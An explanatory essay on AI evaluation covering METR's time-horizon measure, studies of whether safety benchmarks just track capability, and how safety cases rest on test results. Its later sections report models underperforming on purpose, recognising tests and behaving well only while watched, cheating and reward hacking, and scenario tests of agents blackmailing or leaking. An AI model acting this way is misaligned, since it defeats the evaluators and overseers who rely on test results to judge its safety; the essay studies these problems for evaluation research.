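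The scale has another problem. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026), the Berkeley statisticians Nguyen and Fithian estimated how difficult each task was for AI and found that difficulty hardly rises between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. They do not dispute that the horizon has grown exponentially.

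These time horizons cover only software, machine learning and cybersecurity tasks. In its note, METR puts horizons for using a computer by looking at the screen 40 to 100 times lower, and guesses that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a two-minute horizon for making coffee in the real world.

### How far METR can still measure

By early 2026 the best models were passing most of the tasks. To find a model's 50% point, METR needs tasks both shorter and longer than that point, but it had few long ones, and their human completion times were often guesses. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, reports an estimate of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with an interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. In May METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more and noted that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

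Longer tasks cost more to calibrate. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* estimates that having two people attempt each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take 3,200 hours of specialist work and easily cost over a million dollars, not including task design.

METR released a new version of the measure on 20 November 2026, with much longer tasks and some open-ended ones. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) say in their title that the skills models need for AI research are growing quickly and becoming more difficult to measure. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays a report by The Information that GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon is doubling every 3.6 months. At that rate, the horizon would grow from 40 hours to a working month of 167 hours in about seven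 and a half months. Kwa and colleagues had projected that it would reach a month between mid-2028 and mid-2031.

The models did worse when a task called for judgment. METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Treating the week-long horizon as a measure of research ability in general overestimates what these models can do, because much of research is choosing what to study.

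Figures from AI developers support the same conclusion. OpenAI and Google have begun to publish horizons for work their own staff do with AI. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared these with horizons extrapolated from METR's graph and found that, at 80% success, the extrapolations were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. Naam estimated the METR horizons from a different capability index, so part of the gap may come from that conversion. But a factor of 33 is far larger than the errors ErnestScribbler found, and the messiness of real work probably explains much of it.

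### The last measure developers should optimise

Cole Wyeth, an AI safety researcher, found the time horizon very helpful for thinking about how soon powerful AI might arrive, but objected that it was one of the last benchmarks developers should optimise. A model with a long horizon acts on its own for many steps, and METR's tasks are the kind that matter for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems. Wyeth accepted that the leading companies could run similar tests privately, but saw a danger in publishing the measure because that made it a more prominent way to compare companies.

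A METR researcher, speaking only for themselves, replied that companies already believe in recursive self-improvement and openly aim for it, but the public doesn't believe in it. The researcher argued that publishing lets the public know what the companies already think, and that METR helps people act on it by talking to policymakers and helping companies write safety policies. This is Christiano's 2023 argument applied to one graph. The researcher thought some hype was unavoidable when so many people were excited about AI, but judged the project strongly positive overall.

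METR also tried to limit the racing. According to the researcher, it chose not to colour the models on its graph by company or publish a leaderboard. It also discussed risks in several parts of the paper and followed up with caveats and further studies. It kept many tasks private, though mostly to protect the test's validity. It could have done more by publishing less often, seeking less publicity or making a worse benchmark, but none of these appealed to the researcher at the time.

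These choices probably do little to stop comparisons, because the graph labels each model and anyone can see which company's is highest. Keeping tasks private does more. When METR runs its tasks on an open model hosted by a company, it requires the company to keep no record of the data.

The researcher also said that more capable agents had misbehaved somewhat less than expected, so a small push was unlikely to make them dangerous in the near term. That argument is much less convincing now. The researcher made it when models could do tasks of a couple of hours, before the break-in at Hugging Face.

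An employee of a leading developer wrote in the same discussion that outsiders exaggerate how much companies care about benchmarks, since companies with hundreds of millions of users are competing for customers who mostly don't know the scores. The employee said their company did care about long tasks and about AI research, but that METR's benchmark had "nothing to do with it". One employee may not know what everyone else in a company is doing, and has some reason to play down racing. Still, developers would have obvious commercial reasons to want a model that can do a day's work unaided even if METR did not exist.

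### Investors and the press

METR's time horizon graph has attracted attention well beyond AI research. Coast FM's *AI is developing so fast it is becoming hard to measure* (2026) said the technology world seemed, on some days, to hang on the graph's next update. The Star's *How do you measure an AI boom?*, a New York Times article, reported that Wall Street investors were studying the graph obsessively, and repeated a joke that it was holding up the global stock market. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* quoted a Google DeepMind engineer who called the benchmark many people's introduction to the idea that AI will be a big deal.

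The New York Times article also says that OpenAI and Anthropic have competed to beat each other's scores, and that companies have spent hundreds of billions of dollars on chips and data centres hoping to keep the line going up. If that were literally true, it would settle the argument in Wyeth's favour. But the article gives no example of a decision a company made because of its score, and companies were building data centres on that scale because they expected to sell AI services.

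The graph could more plausibly speed up AI progress by attracting investment than by making developers compete for a higher score. The Sequoia partners mentioned earlier built their case for agents around it, and a clear exponential curve is easier to present to an investment committee than a table of benchmark results. Neither reply to Wyeth addresses investment. The METR researcher discussed how companies and their customers behave, and the employee discussed what users care about. The graph could persuade even an investor who has never used a coding agent, and the developer that gets the money can spend it on whatever it likes.

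It is hard to say how much extra investment the graph caused, because investors could also see that these companies' revenue was growing quickly. But if the graph caused even 1% of the spending, that would be billions of dollars, many times METR's budget.

### How useful the test is to a developer

The time horizon is a rather poor guide for daily development. An evaluation takes METR at least one to two weeks and involves around a thousand runs, with several people checking suspicious ones for reward hacking. The result is uncertain by a factor of about two in each direction. Comparisons between models are somewhat more precise because the errors are correlated, but METR's note says it makes little sense to care whether a model is 10% or 20% ahead of the previous best. A developer choosing between two versions of a model usually needs to detect differences of about that size.

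This is the reverse of what Koyejo found in image recognition, where the old test ranked models well but gave the wrong absolute scores. METR's measure works best for estimating the rate of progress over several years, which legislators and forecasters need but which is of little use to engineers.

A developer could probably have raised its score without building a better model. A critic pointed out that the original test had only 14 tasks that take people between one and four hours, the range in which the leading models were improving during 2025. METR had published short descriptions of all the tasks in the collection from which these were drawn, so a developer could have bought similar tasks for training.

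One to four hours is two doublings, so there were about seven tasks per doubling. If the tasks were evenly spread and counted equally, each extra pass would lengthen the horizon on the fitted curve by roughly a seventh of a doubling, or about 10%. Two extra passes would raise a one-hour horizon to about 73 minutes. That gain is well within the margin of error, but newspapers and investors tend to look at the central estimate. The critic did not accuse anyone of doing this, and noted that developers have other reasons to train on cybersecurity and machine-learning tasks.

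The larger benefit to developers may come from METR's attempts to make its tasks more realistic. METR points out in its note that models train so heavily on automatically graded tasks that a benchmark made of them tends to overstate how well the models do real work. To avoid that, METR would have to build more realistic environments than the developers have. If METR published a method for doing this, it would give developers something they already pay a lot for.

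### Forecasts, policy and risk assessments

Forecasters have used the time horizon more than anyone else. The AI Futures Project, which wrote the scenario AI 2027, called it "the best benchmark currently available for extrapolating to very capable AIs", as quoted in Transformer. Greenblatt had thought a horizon of eight hours by August 2025 was possible. When the measurements came in far below that, he concluded that progress had been somewhat faster than before but not dramatically so.

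Cotra, who now works at METR, predicted in January 2026 that the longest horizon would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year, with a one in five chance that it would exceed about 40. Within two months she thought the forecast was much too conservative. The horizon reported in November, a working week, is near the top of her range. Extrapolating the long-run trend alone would have given less than 20 hours, so a forecaster who relied on the trend would also have been surprised, though probably less than one who ignored it.

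Economists also use METR's time horizon. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026), a paper on how coding agents change the software business, extends the trend to a horizon of one working year. It excludes the most capable models, those with measured horizons above 16 hours, because METR considers measurements in that range unreliable.

The measure's documented uses in policy are fairly limited. *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress*, an explainer, calls METR's graph a key reference for the International AI Safety Report, which many governments support. Nguyen and Fithian write that the graph helped prompt calls for a slowdown, including from the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio and Senator Bernie Sanders, before the subject reached the front pages in the summer of 2026. Bengio had been warning about AI for years, so the graph may have helped him illustrate his view more than it changed it.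 METR also gives technical assistance to the European AI Office, but that work covers much more than time horizons.

METR also evaluates models for risk before release. Its *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) describes an assessment of whether GPT-5 or its near successors could cause a catastrophic loss of control. GPT-5's time horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes was not enough by itself to rule this out, because the model could have been hiding its ability. METR used an AI system to review GPT-5's reasoning, which helped it conclude that deliberate underperformance was unlikely. It also obtained OpenAI's answers to a list of questions about whether the results could be misleading. OpenAI might have made the same decision about releasing GPT-5 without METR, but then only OpenAI would have checked for this risk.

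By late 2026 METR was relying less on public tests for its most important judgments. For example, its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) used internal company data.

### What would show that developers steer by it

The METR researcher suggested that if the measure were mainly driving investment in self-improving AI, companies would be asking METR how to make their models better agents, business customers would choose models by time horizon, and leaked or public plans would set targets such as a 16-hour horizon by the second quarter. Moore's law probably sped up the semiconductor industry in this way, by letting chip makers plan for the next step on the curve. The researcher had seen none of these signs in AI.

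METR added no models to the graph between May and October 2026, which allows another test of whether developers were guided by their position on it. If they were, one might expect progress on long tasks to slow during those months, or to shift towards something with a visible score. The doubling time reported in November was 3.6 months, close to the three to four months reported in the spring. However, developers had private measures. Naam's comparison uses OpenAI horizons for June and October, so OpenAI was tracking something similar itself by then.

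That is the best evidence so far that METR's work has changed how developers measure their models. OpenAI and Google publish their figures to describe what AI is doing inside the companies. These figures are useful to outsiders, and Naam could not have criticised the extrapolations without them. But a company that records its models' time horizon every few months could easily start setting targets for it. An internal plan with such a target, or a case where a developer chose one version of a model over another because of its time horizon, would be strong evidence for Wyeth's concern.

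METR could look for cruder targeting in its own data by checking whether new models are improving faster on tasks that developers know about than on private tasks of the same length. As with FrontierMath's held-out problems, a developer that had simply got better at long tasks would pass this check. To detect whether the graph steered developers towards long tasks, someone would need to know how spending on long-task training changed after the graph came out in March 2025, compared with spending on other skills that customers wanted. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found that progress had sped up mainly in programming and mathematics, which developers had explicitly targeted and where programs can check the answers. Developers would have had reason to favour software even without METR, and Rein told AXRP that METR chose software partly because developers were already concentrating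 on it.

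## Whether safety benchmarks measure more than general capability

METR presents the time horizon as a measure of capability, so a developer that raises it can't easily claim to have made its model safer. Many other benchmarks are meant to measure safety, for example whether a model is honest or refuses to help a criminal. If scores on such a test rise mainly because models are becoming more capable in general, a developer can do well on it just by training a larger model, and a safety funder who paid for the test has funded another capability benchmark.

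### A correlation for each safety benchmark

*Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart et al., 2024) was the first large attempt to check whether safety benchmarks measure more than general capability. The team, led from CAIS, studied 26 chat models and 27 base models, which have not yet been trained to follow instructions.

They first needed a single number for each model's general capability. They took scores on 12 capability benchmarks, covering subjects like school mathematics, medicine and common sense, and rescaled each benchmark to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. They then used principal component analysis, which finds the weights that spread the models as far apart as possible:

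capability = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + w₁₂z₁₂

Here *z*₁ is a model's rescaled score on the first benchmark and *w*₁ is that benchmark's weight. Mixtral 8x22B, one of the strongest chat models, got 4.85, and a very small Qwen model got −7.56. This one number accounted for 71% of the variation in the chat models' scores and 78% in the base models'.

Next, they adjusted every safety benchmark so that a higher score meant a safer model, and compared the order of the models on that benchmark with their order on capability. Their measure was Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when the two orders match, −1 when one is the reverse of the other, and near 0 when they are unrelated. Suppose five models rank 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 on capability and 2, 1, 3, 5, 4 on honesty. Four models differ by one place, so the squared differences add up to 4 and the correlation is

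1 − (6 × 4) ÷ (5 × (5² − 1)) = 0.8

For comparison, the capability benchmarks correlated with each other at 0.68 on average. Ren and colleagues treated anything below 0.40 as low. These are their results for chat models:

| Subject of the benchmark | Benchmark | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| Giving answers people prefer | MT-Bench | 0.79 |
| Giving answers people prefer | Chatbot Arena | 0.62 |
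| Knowing everyday moral norms | ETHICS | 0.82 |
| Avoiding common misconceptions | TruthfulQA | 0.81 |
| Hard questions for experiments in supervising AI | GPQA | 0.78 |
| Long texts for experiments in supervising AI | QuALITY | 0.89 |
| Coping with tricky or altered text | ANLI, AdvGLUE, AdvGLUE++ | 0.46 to 0.82 |
| Avoiding social bias | CrowS-Pairs, Discrim-Eval | 0.29 and 0.33 |
| Avoiding social bias in ambiguous situations | BBQ Ambiguous | −0.37 |
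| Resisting jailbreaks (prompts that get round safeguards) | Three kinds of attack | −0.43 to −0.28 |
| Behaving ethically in text adventures | MACHIAVELLI | −0.50 |
| Not just repeating the user's opinion | Sycophancy | −0.67 |
| Lacking knowledge useful for weapons and cyberattacks | WMDP | −0.88 to −0.81 |

"Safetywashing" (2024) found that around half of the safety benchmarks it examined correlated highly with general capability. That fraction depends on which benchmarks were included, so the differences between types of benchmark are more informative. Tests of whether a model knows the right answer, including the morally right answer, mostly correlated highly with capability. Tests of how a model behaves under pressure or temptation mostly did not, and more capable models did worse on some of them.

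Ren and colleagues warn against relying on that distinction without measuring how benchmark scores correlate with general capability. People had made similar arguments for studying altered text and jailbreaks, since both involve someone trying to fool the model, but the correlations had opposite signs.

### Capability gains presented as safety gains

*Safetywashing: Do AI Safety Benchmarks Actually Measure Safety Progress?* uses "safetywashing" to mean passing off capability gains as safety gains. It attributes the practice partly to the assumption that anything a safety team publishes is safety research. Companies also report safety scores that correlate with general capability to look responsible, and researchers describe ordinary capabilities work as safety work when they apply for grants.

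Their clearest example involves BBQ, a bias benchmark. Some of its questions are ambiguous, and the right answer is that there isn't enough information, while others can be answered from the passage. The designers included the second kind as a comparison. Those questions test reading comprehension, and scores on them have a 0.77 correlation with general capability. Google DeepMind nevertheless reported these scores as a safety metric for its Gemma models. One example doesn't show how common this practice is, but it shows that a designer's instructions may not prevent it.

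Ren and colleagues propose that safety researchers focus on problems that will remain as models become more capable, and that designers of new safety benchmarks report how strongly scores correlate with general capability. Their proposal is a quantitative version of differential progress. If larger models will be more truthful anyway, funding work on truthfulness only makes the improvement come sooner, whereas sycophancy may get worse unless somebody works on it.

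But a rank correlation does not show when or whether a problem will go away. Suppose the most capable of 20 models gives dangerous medical advice in 5% of cases, the next in 6%, and so on up to 24% for the weakest. Safety and capability then correlate perfectly, but 5% may still be far too high for a model that millions of people use.

### Re-tests on newer models

The models in the 2024 study are weak by current standards, but later work has mostly found a similar pattern. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025) separates honesty from accuracy by checking what a model believes and then whether it contradicts that belief under pressure. Across 27 models, the computing power used in training correlated with accuracy at 0.87 and with honesty at −0.60. A test like TruthfulQA can't separate honesty from accuracy, because a model that gives a false answer may be lying or may not know the right one.

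*PropensityBench* (2025), which tests how inclined models are to do dangerous things, found a correlation of only about 0.10 between safety and general capability. It used LMArena ratings to measure capability. Ren and colleagues had listed LMArena, then called Chatbot Arena, as a test of alignment, but the correlation of 0.62 they found between its ratings and general capability suggested that it belonged with the capability benchmarks.

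Results for AI agents are less consistent. In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) measured capability with two knowledge tests. Among about 20 models, scores on these tests correlated at 0.60 with success on multi-step tasks, but at −0.44 with avoiding blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios. When they extended the second comparison to 40 models, the correlation was −0.16, but the uncertainty was too large to say whether it had really changed.

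Wang and colleagues also found that models from different developers differed in safety even when their capability scores were similar. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* found that the effectiveness of safeguards varied greatly between developers. Capability alone doesn't explain these differences, though neither result proves that the developers' safety work caused them.

In September 2026, Desai, Truong and colleagues published the largest re-test, *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*. They ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and kept 48 benchmarks for the main analysis. They adapted a procedure that psychologists have used since 1959 to check construct validity, meaning how well a test measures the abstract quality it is meant to measure, such as honesty. The procedure checks whether tests of the same quality agree with each other (convergent validity) and whether tests of different qualities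 agree less (discriminant validity). Ren and colleagues had examined only discriminant validity, and only against capability.

Many safety benchmarks did badly on both. Tests of bias often disagreed with each other, as did tests of refusal. Tests of ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour correlated more strongly with capability benchmarks than with other tests with the same label, although the correlation was negative for privacy and unsafe behaviour. The results were similar for models released before and after October 2024.

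BBQ is again an example. In one question, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the model must say who is strong. A biased model might answer "John", but so might a model that just reasons badly. Desai and colleagues found that accuracy on BBQ correlated more strongly with reasoning benchmarks than with other bias benchmarks. BBQ accuracy is often the only bias result that companies publish with a new model.

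How a test is graded can affect how it ranks models more than what it is meant to measure. Tests that used an AI model as the grader tended to rank models alike, even when they were meant to measure different things. Two honesty tests with the same kind of grader might therefore produce similar rankings because of the grader rather than because both measure honesty.

### Differences between models and the effects of research

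A correlation across models describes how existing models differ, but it doesn't show what happens when a researcher changes one of them. If every developer adopted a method that raised each model's truthfulness score by ten points, every model would improve. The models would stay in the same order, so the correlation between truthfulness and capability wouldn't change.

Calibration provides a real example. A well-calibrated model is right 70% of the time when it says it is 70% sure. One common measure, the Brier score, is the average squared difference between the stated probabilities and the outcomes, so lower is better. It combines calibration error with a second term that depends on accuracy. Take two perfectly calibrated models, one always 70% sure and the other always 95% sure:

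first model: 0 + 0.70 × 0.30 = 0.21

second model: 0 + 0.95 × 0.05 ≈ 0.05

A model can get a much better Brier score, which is used to measure calibration, only because it knows more. Across chat models, the Brier score correlated with accuracy at 0.96, while a measure of calibration error alone correlated at 0.20. But Ren and colleagues accept that the Brier score can work well for comparing calibration methods on a single model, so a project that used it that way could be good safety research despite the high correlation across models.

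GPQA deserves a similar defence. Rein and others wrote its questions partly so that researchers could study how people might get reliable answers from an AI that knows more than they do. Such a study can keep the model fixed and vary the method of supervision, so its result is how well each method works, not the model's own score on the questions. Ren and colleagues reply that rules like "keep the model fixed" have rarely lasted once a benchmark became popular, which is a fair point about benchmarks but not an objection to any particular study.

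Capability and safety can also rise together without either causing the other, because newer models tend to be more capable and have usually had more safety training. Epoch AI's *Benchmark scores are well correlated* notes that models released years apart differ on almost any task, which inflates correlations.

Successful safety research could raise the correlation. Ren and colleagues suggest judging safety techniques partly by whether they make safety improve with scale. If researchers found such a technique and every developer adopted it, someone who looked only at the correlation might conclude that safety research had been unnecessary.

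WMDP tests knowledge of biology, chemistry and cybersecurity that could help an attacker. Ren and colleagues counted correct answers against the model. If they had counted them in its favour, the biology part would have correlated with capability at +0.88, almost as high as QuALITY. This is expected because a model that knows a lot of biology will usually know more about pathogens. A test of dangerous knowledge that did not correlate with capability would probably be a bad test. Such tests matter for safety because they help people decide when a model needs safeguards and help developers check whether they have succeeded in removing the knowledge.

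Ren and colleagues don't consider WMDP a problem, because a developer can't improve the safety score by making the model more capable. But a model can score better by being less capable, and this affects tests of behaviour too. Wang and colleagues point out that AgentHarm, a test of whether agents carry out harmful tasks, counts a failed attempt as safe. In their comparison of 18 models, Llama-3.1-8B had the best AgentHarm score but was among the weakest on science questions. It may have refused more often, or it may have been worse at carrying out the tasks.

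### Noise that looks like independence

A test can also have a low correlation with capability because its scores are partly random. The reliability of a test is the share of the variation in its scores that comes from real differences between models rather than from luck. Unreliability reduces correlations according to a standard formula, which is only approximate for ranks:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of test A × reliability of test B)

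Suppose an honesty benchmark is really almost a pure capability test, with a true correlation of 0.9. If its reliability is 0.5 and that of the capability score is 0.9, the observed correlation is

0.9 × √(0.5 × 0.9) ≈ 0.60

That is below the average correlation between two capability benchmarks in the 2024 study. A designer could therefore make a benchmark look more like a safety test by making it less reliable. For example, a grader that tossed a coin for each answer would produce scores with almost no correlation with capability. Ren and colleagues say that a low correlation does not show that a benchmark is good. They advise designers to report the correlation, which would be more useful if designers also reported the benchmark's reliability.

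Noise is unlikely to explain all of the low correlations. A true correlation of 0.9 would fall below the cutoff of 0.40 only if the safety test's reliability were under about 0.22, while a true correlation of 0.6 would do so at a reliability of 0.49. The bias tests, at 0.29 and 0.33, could therefore have a moderate true correlation with capabilities, but probably not a very strong one. Noise also can't account for the strong negative correlations for sycophancy and dangerous knowledge, because it pulls correlations towards zero without reversing their sign.

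Figures for reliability are scarce. Wang and colleagues report that two halves of their blackmail and leaking test had a correlation of 0.70. By another standard formula, the whole test would then have a reliability of about 2 × 0.70 ÷ 1.70, or 0.82. With that reliability, a true correlation of 0.9 would still appear as about 0.77. Desai and colleagues compared their rankings with an earlier project's and found an average agreement of 0.74 on ten benchmarks, but 0.25 on four others where the answer format had caused problems. Both averages are rough because the two projects had only three models in common.

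Small samples also make these correlations uncertain. With 26 models, an observed correlation of 0.29 is compatible with a true value from about −0.1 to 0.6, and the uncertainty is greater if several of the models are closely related. Wang and colleagues tested seven models and found a correlation of −0.64 between recognising harmless behaviour and avoiding harmful tasks, which looked like a trade-off, but with 18 models the correlation was 0.02. When they drew random groups of seven from the 18, a quarter of the groups had a correlation of at least 0.5, positive or negative.

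### The review of 445 benchmarks

These studies infer what a benchmark measures from its scores. *Measuring what Matters*, a study led from the University of Oxford, instead examines how researchers design benchmarks. The team started with 46,114 articles from six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing, mostly from 2018 to 2024. A keyword search narrowed these to 2,189, and screening by an AI model left 522. From those, 29 expert reviewers chose the 445 that introduced a new benchmark or substantially changed an old one.

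| Weakness | Share of the 445 articles |
|---|---|
| No definition of the quality measured | 22% |
| A definition that experts dispute | 37% |
| Tasks chosen only because they were easy to obtain | 12% |
| Data reused from an earlier benchmark | 43% |
| No evidence that the benchmark is valid | 47% |

Reusing data makes contamination more likely, though it isn't always a fault. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. Disputed definitions were a particular problem for alignment benchmarks, which often measure qualities such as "harmlessness". If two teams define a word differently, their tests may give different results even if both are well made. This could explain some of the weak agreement that Desai and colleagues found.

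The percentages are approximate, because two reviewers who assessed the same 46 articles agreed only moderately (0.52, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce). Only about 8% of the benchmarks concerned alignment, so the review mostly describes capability tests. It may also have missed benchmarks that companies release without peer review.

The review makes eight recommendations. Designers should define what they want to measure, keep other skills from affecting the score, choose representative tasks and explain any reuse of old data. They should also check for contamination, use statistics to compare models, study the errors, and argue explicitly that the test is valid. In *When high scores don't mean high intelligence*, lead author Andrew Bean relays a colleague's comment that the recommendations are partly "well-known practices for writing a valid scientific paper".

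### What safety gains that developers do not

Much of that advice would also help developers. *Measuring what Matters* says that the errors models make on a valid test will point to useful research directions. It gives the example of GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, on which other researchers classified models' mistakes and used the results to guide improvements in later models. Funders of better error analysis for reasoning benchmarks can expect developers to use it, as developers did with the audits of coding tests.

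Some benchmarks, such as MASK, do measure a safety property separately from capability. MASK adds little for a developer that wants a model to know more, because plenty of accuracy tests already exist. To raise a model's MASK score, the developer has to make the model lie less, which is the kind of optimisation a safety funder would want. Models can recognise such tests and behave well only while being tested, but that weakness does not make the tests useful for measuring capability.

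Validity research can also show that a safety score is close to meaningless. In R-Judge, a model reads records of what AI agents did and judges whether their actions were unsafe. Wang and colleagues calculated that a program that always answered "unsafe" would score 0.69 on the benchmark's main measure, higher than five of the 21 models they tested. A company that used this score to choose a model to monitor its agents could end up with one that flagged everything, and people would soon learn to ignore its warnings.

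Safety teams need to know about harm as well as failures, and present benchmarks seldom help with that. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026), in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, reviewed 210 safety benchmarks. They found that 79% relied mainly on pass or fail rates, and only 36 benchmarks distinguished between more and less severe harm. They suggest multiplying a model's failure rate by how often people make the kind of request in question. Using the figures they report for one model, the rates of potentially harmful answers are

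hateful content: 4.9% × 0.14% ≈ 0.007% of all requests

sexual content: 15.2% × 5.93% ≈ 0.9% of all requests

The model failed about three times as often on the second kind of request, but users would encounter those failures about 130 times as often. A regulator could use these figures, along with how much harm each failure does, to decide which failures to investigate first, but they would not help anyone train a more capable model.

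Some of this work still has commercial value. Customers want agents that resist manipulation and don't refuse harmless requests, so developers have reason to pay for those tests themselves. They have less reason to pay for research showing that a safety score they advertise actually measures reasoning. That research can take fairly little computing. Desai and colleagues used about 1,050 hours on a single advanced chip and published all their data, so the designer of a new honesty test can run it on some of the same models and check whether it, too, just measures reasoning.

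## Safety cases and laws that depend on test results

Developers of advanced AI increasingly have to explain why they think a model is safe enough to release. They often argue that the model probably can't do serious harm with a dangerous skill because it failed tests of that skill. Safety cases include such inability arguments, and laws in Europe and California require developers to report some of the testing behind them. New York's law will do the same from January 2027.

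### From failed tests to a claim of safety

Suppose a developer wants to show that its model wouldn't help a criminal gang break into hospital computers. It starts with a threat model, an account of who would do what with the AI. Here, the gang would ask the model to find an unknown flaw in the hospital's software. Testers can't attack a real hospital, so they choose a proxy task, such as exploiting flaws in 30 test programs. They try to elicit the model's best performance, but it still fails every time. The developer then checks that this result is far enough below the level it would consider dangerous to leave a margin for error.

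Each step depends on a claim about validity.

| Step | What has to be true | How it could be false |
|---|---|---|
| Threat model | The gang needs a new software flaw | The model could write convincing emails to hospital staff instead |
| Proxy task | The test programs are no harder to attack than the hospital's | The hospital runs old software that is easier to break into |
| Elicitation | The testers got as much out of the model as the gang would | The gang builds better tools |
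| Result | The model failed because it lacks the skill | It refused, failed on purpose, or met a faulty grader |
| Margin | The gap is larger than the likely errors | A new tool closes it a few months after release |

The argument fails if any of these claims is false. If the five claims are independent and each is 90% likely to be true, the chance that all are true is 0.9⁵, or about 59%. Making one certain raises that only to about 66%.

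Research on some of the steps also helps capabilities more than research on others. A study of how gangs attack hospitals would do little to help a developer train a better model, but new proxy tasks and elicitation tools could be quite useful.

### What 30 failures show

If a model's true success rate is *p*, the chance that it fails 30 independent attempts in a row is (1 − *p*)³⁰. The highest rate compatible with 30 failures at 95% confidence is the one at which that chance falls to 5%:

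(1 − p)³⁰ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/30) ≈ 9.5%

The model could therefore still succeed about one time in ten. The upper limit on its success rate is roughly 3 divided by the number of attempts, so testers would need about 300 failures and no successes to bring it down to 1%. An attacker can also keep trying. At a success rate of 9.5%, ten attempts give a 63% chance of at least one success.

The attempts also have to be independent. METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded at some tasks and always failed at others of similar length. If a model behaves like that, six attempts at each of five programs count as only five independent attempts, and the limit is 1 − 0.05^(1/5), or about 45%.

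These calculations apply only to the elicitation the testers used. Barnett and Thiergart (2024) give an example from cybersecurity in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*. GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited only 5% of the flaws in one category of the CyberSecEval 2 benchmark. After a project called Naptime gave it better tools, the model exploited 71% of them on the first attempt and all of them when allowed several attempts.

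A tester who tried 30 of those flaws with the original tools would have had a 21% chance of seeing no successes (0.95³⁰ ≈ 0.21). That tester could have correctly reported a success rate below 10% with those tools, but an attacker with the new ones would have succeeded 70% of the time. A developer that measured 5% and set its danger level at 20% would have had a fourfold margin, but the new tools raised the success rate fourteenfold.

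Naptime's tools could also help a company sell a product that finds security flaws. The EU's official definition of elicitation reflects this overlap, describing it as "technical work to systematically enhance a model's capabilities" with the aim of accurate measurement. A safety funder could avoid much of this overlap by paying for studies of how far past tests underestimated models. These studies would help developers and regulators choose a safety margin without giving anyone a better tool.

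### Why success proves more than failure

Barnett and Thiergart, writing at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argue that tests can set lower bounds on what a model can do but not upper ones. A model that breaks into a test system can do at least that much, but one that fails might have succeeded with better prompts, tools or further training. Nobody has a principled way to tell when elicitation is good enough.

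They allow a partial exception for misuse by people. Testers need to find only what an attacker could get a model to do, not everything it can do. Testers can also have advantages an attacker lacks, such as access to a version without safety training or permission to train the model on the dangerous task. But those advantages disappear if someone steals the model, and testers may not match a government with large resources and secret expertise.

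The problem is worse if the worry is that the model itself will cause harm, because it might use abilities that no human managed to draw out. Developers also may not see the weaker warning signs they hope for before a dangerous ability appears. Barnett and Thiergart point out that the warning sign and the ability may arrive together, or both between two tests. If a developer tests every four months and the ability appears three months after the warning sign, the next test may come too late.

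They describe the lack of upper bounds as a fundamental limit of testing that relies on observed behavior. That is right if an upper bound must be a proof, but most safety decisions rest on probabilities. If experts spend months trying to get a model to finish an hour's work and it still can't, it is unlikely to manage a year-long weapons project. Such arguments were fairly convincing when models were weak, because the gap between the two tasks was huge, but they are much less convincing for models that can finish a week's work.

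### Models that recognise a test

Models can also fail a test on purpose, or behave well only because they recognise that they are being tested. According to Anthropic's 2025 system card, Claude Sonnet 4.5 said it suspected a test in about 13% of one set of automated audits. When Anthropic's researchers suppressed the internal signals associated with that suspicion, the model misbehaved more often in some tests.

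The problem continued in 2026. The International AI Safety Report warned about it. Højmark and colleagues found that some models recognised the researchers' simpler tests for reward-seeking. In July Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, told Axios that models were cheating more and learning to recognise when testers were evaluating them (*The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*).

Suppose a model recognises 80% of tests and behaves perfectly in those, but misbehaves in 5% of all other situations. Testers will measure

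0.8 × 0% + 0.2 × 5% = 1%

although the rate in real use is 5%. Running more tests gives a more precise estimate of the wrong number.

One remedy for tests of ability is to train the model on the task, so that its results better reflect what it can do. Barnett and Thiergart think this might work where people can supply good examples, such as known software flaws, but not for skills that no human has. Another remedy is to make tests more realistic, but realistic test environments are also useful for training models. Suppressing a model's suspicion that it is being tested, as Anthropic did, looks like a better investment for a safety funder, because it makes the test more informative without making the model more useful to customers.

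### What Europe requires

The most detailed requirements are in the EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025). Matthias Samwald, Yoshua Bengio and Marietje Schaake chaired working groups for its safety chapter. Developers can voluntarily sign the Code to help show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, though signing doesn't prove that they do. The safety chapter covers general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning models capable enough to threaten public safety or society as a whole.

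Before putting such a model on the market, a signatory has to test it with methods that are at least state of the art, including open-ended tests for unexpected behaviour. The tests need internal validity (sound conclusions about what happened in the test), external validity (conclusions that hold outside the test) and reproducibility. Testers have to elicit the model's capabilities as well as likely attackers could, and reduce the risk that the model deceives them. The Code says at least 20 business days is appropriate for most tests.

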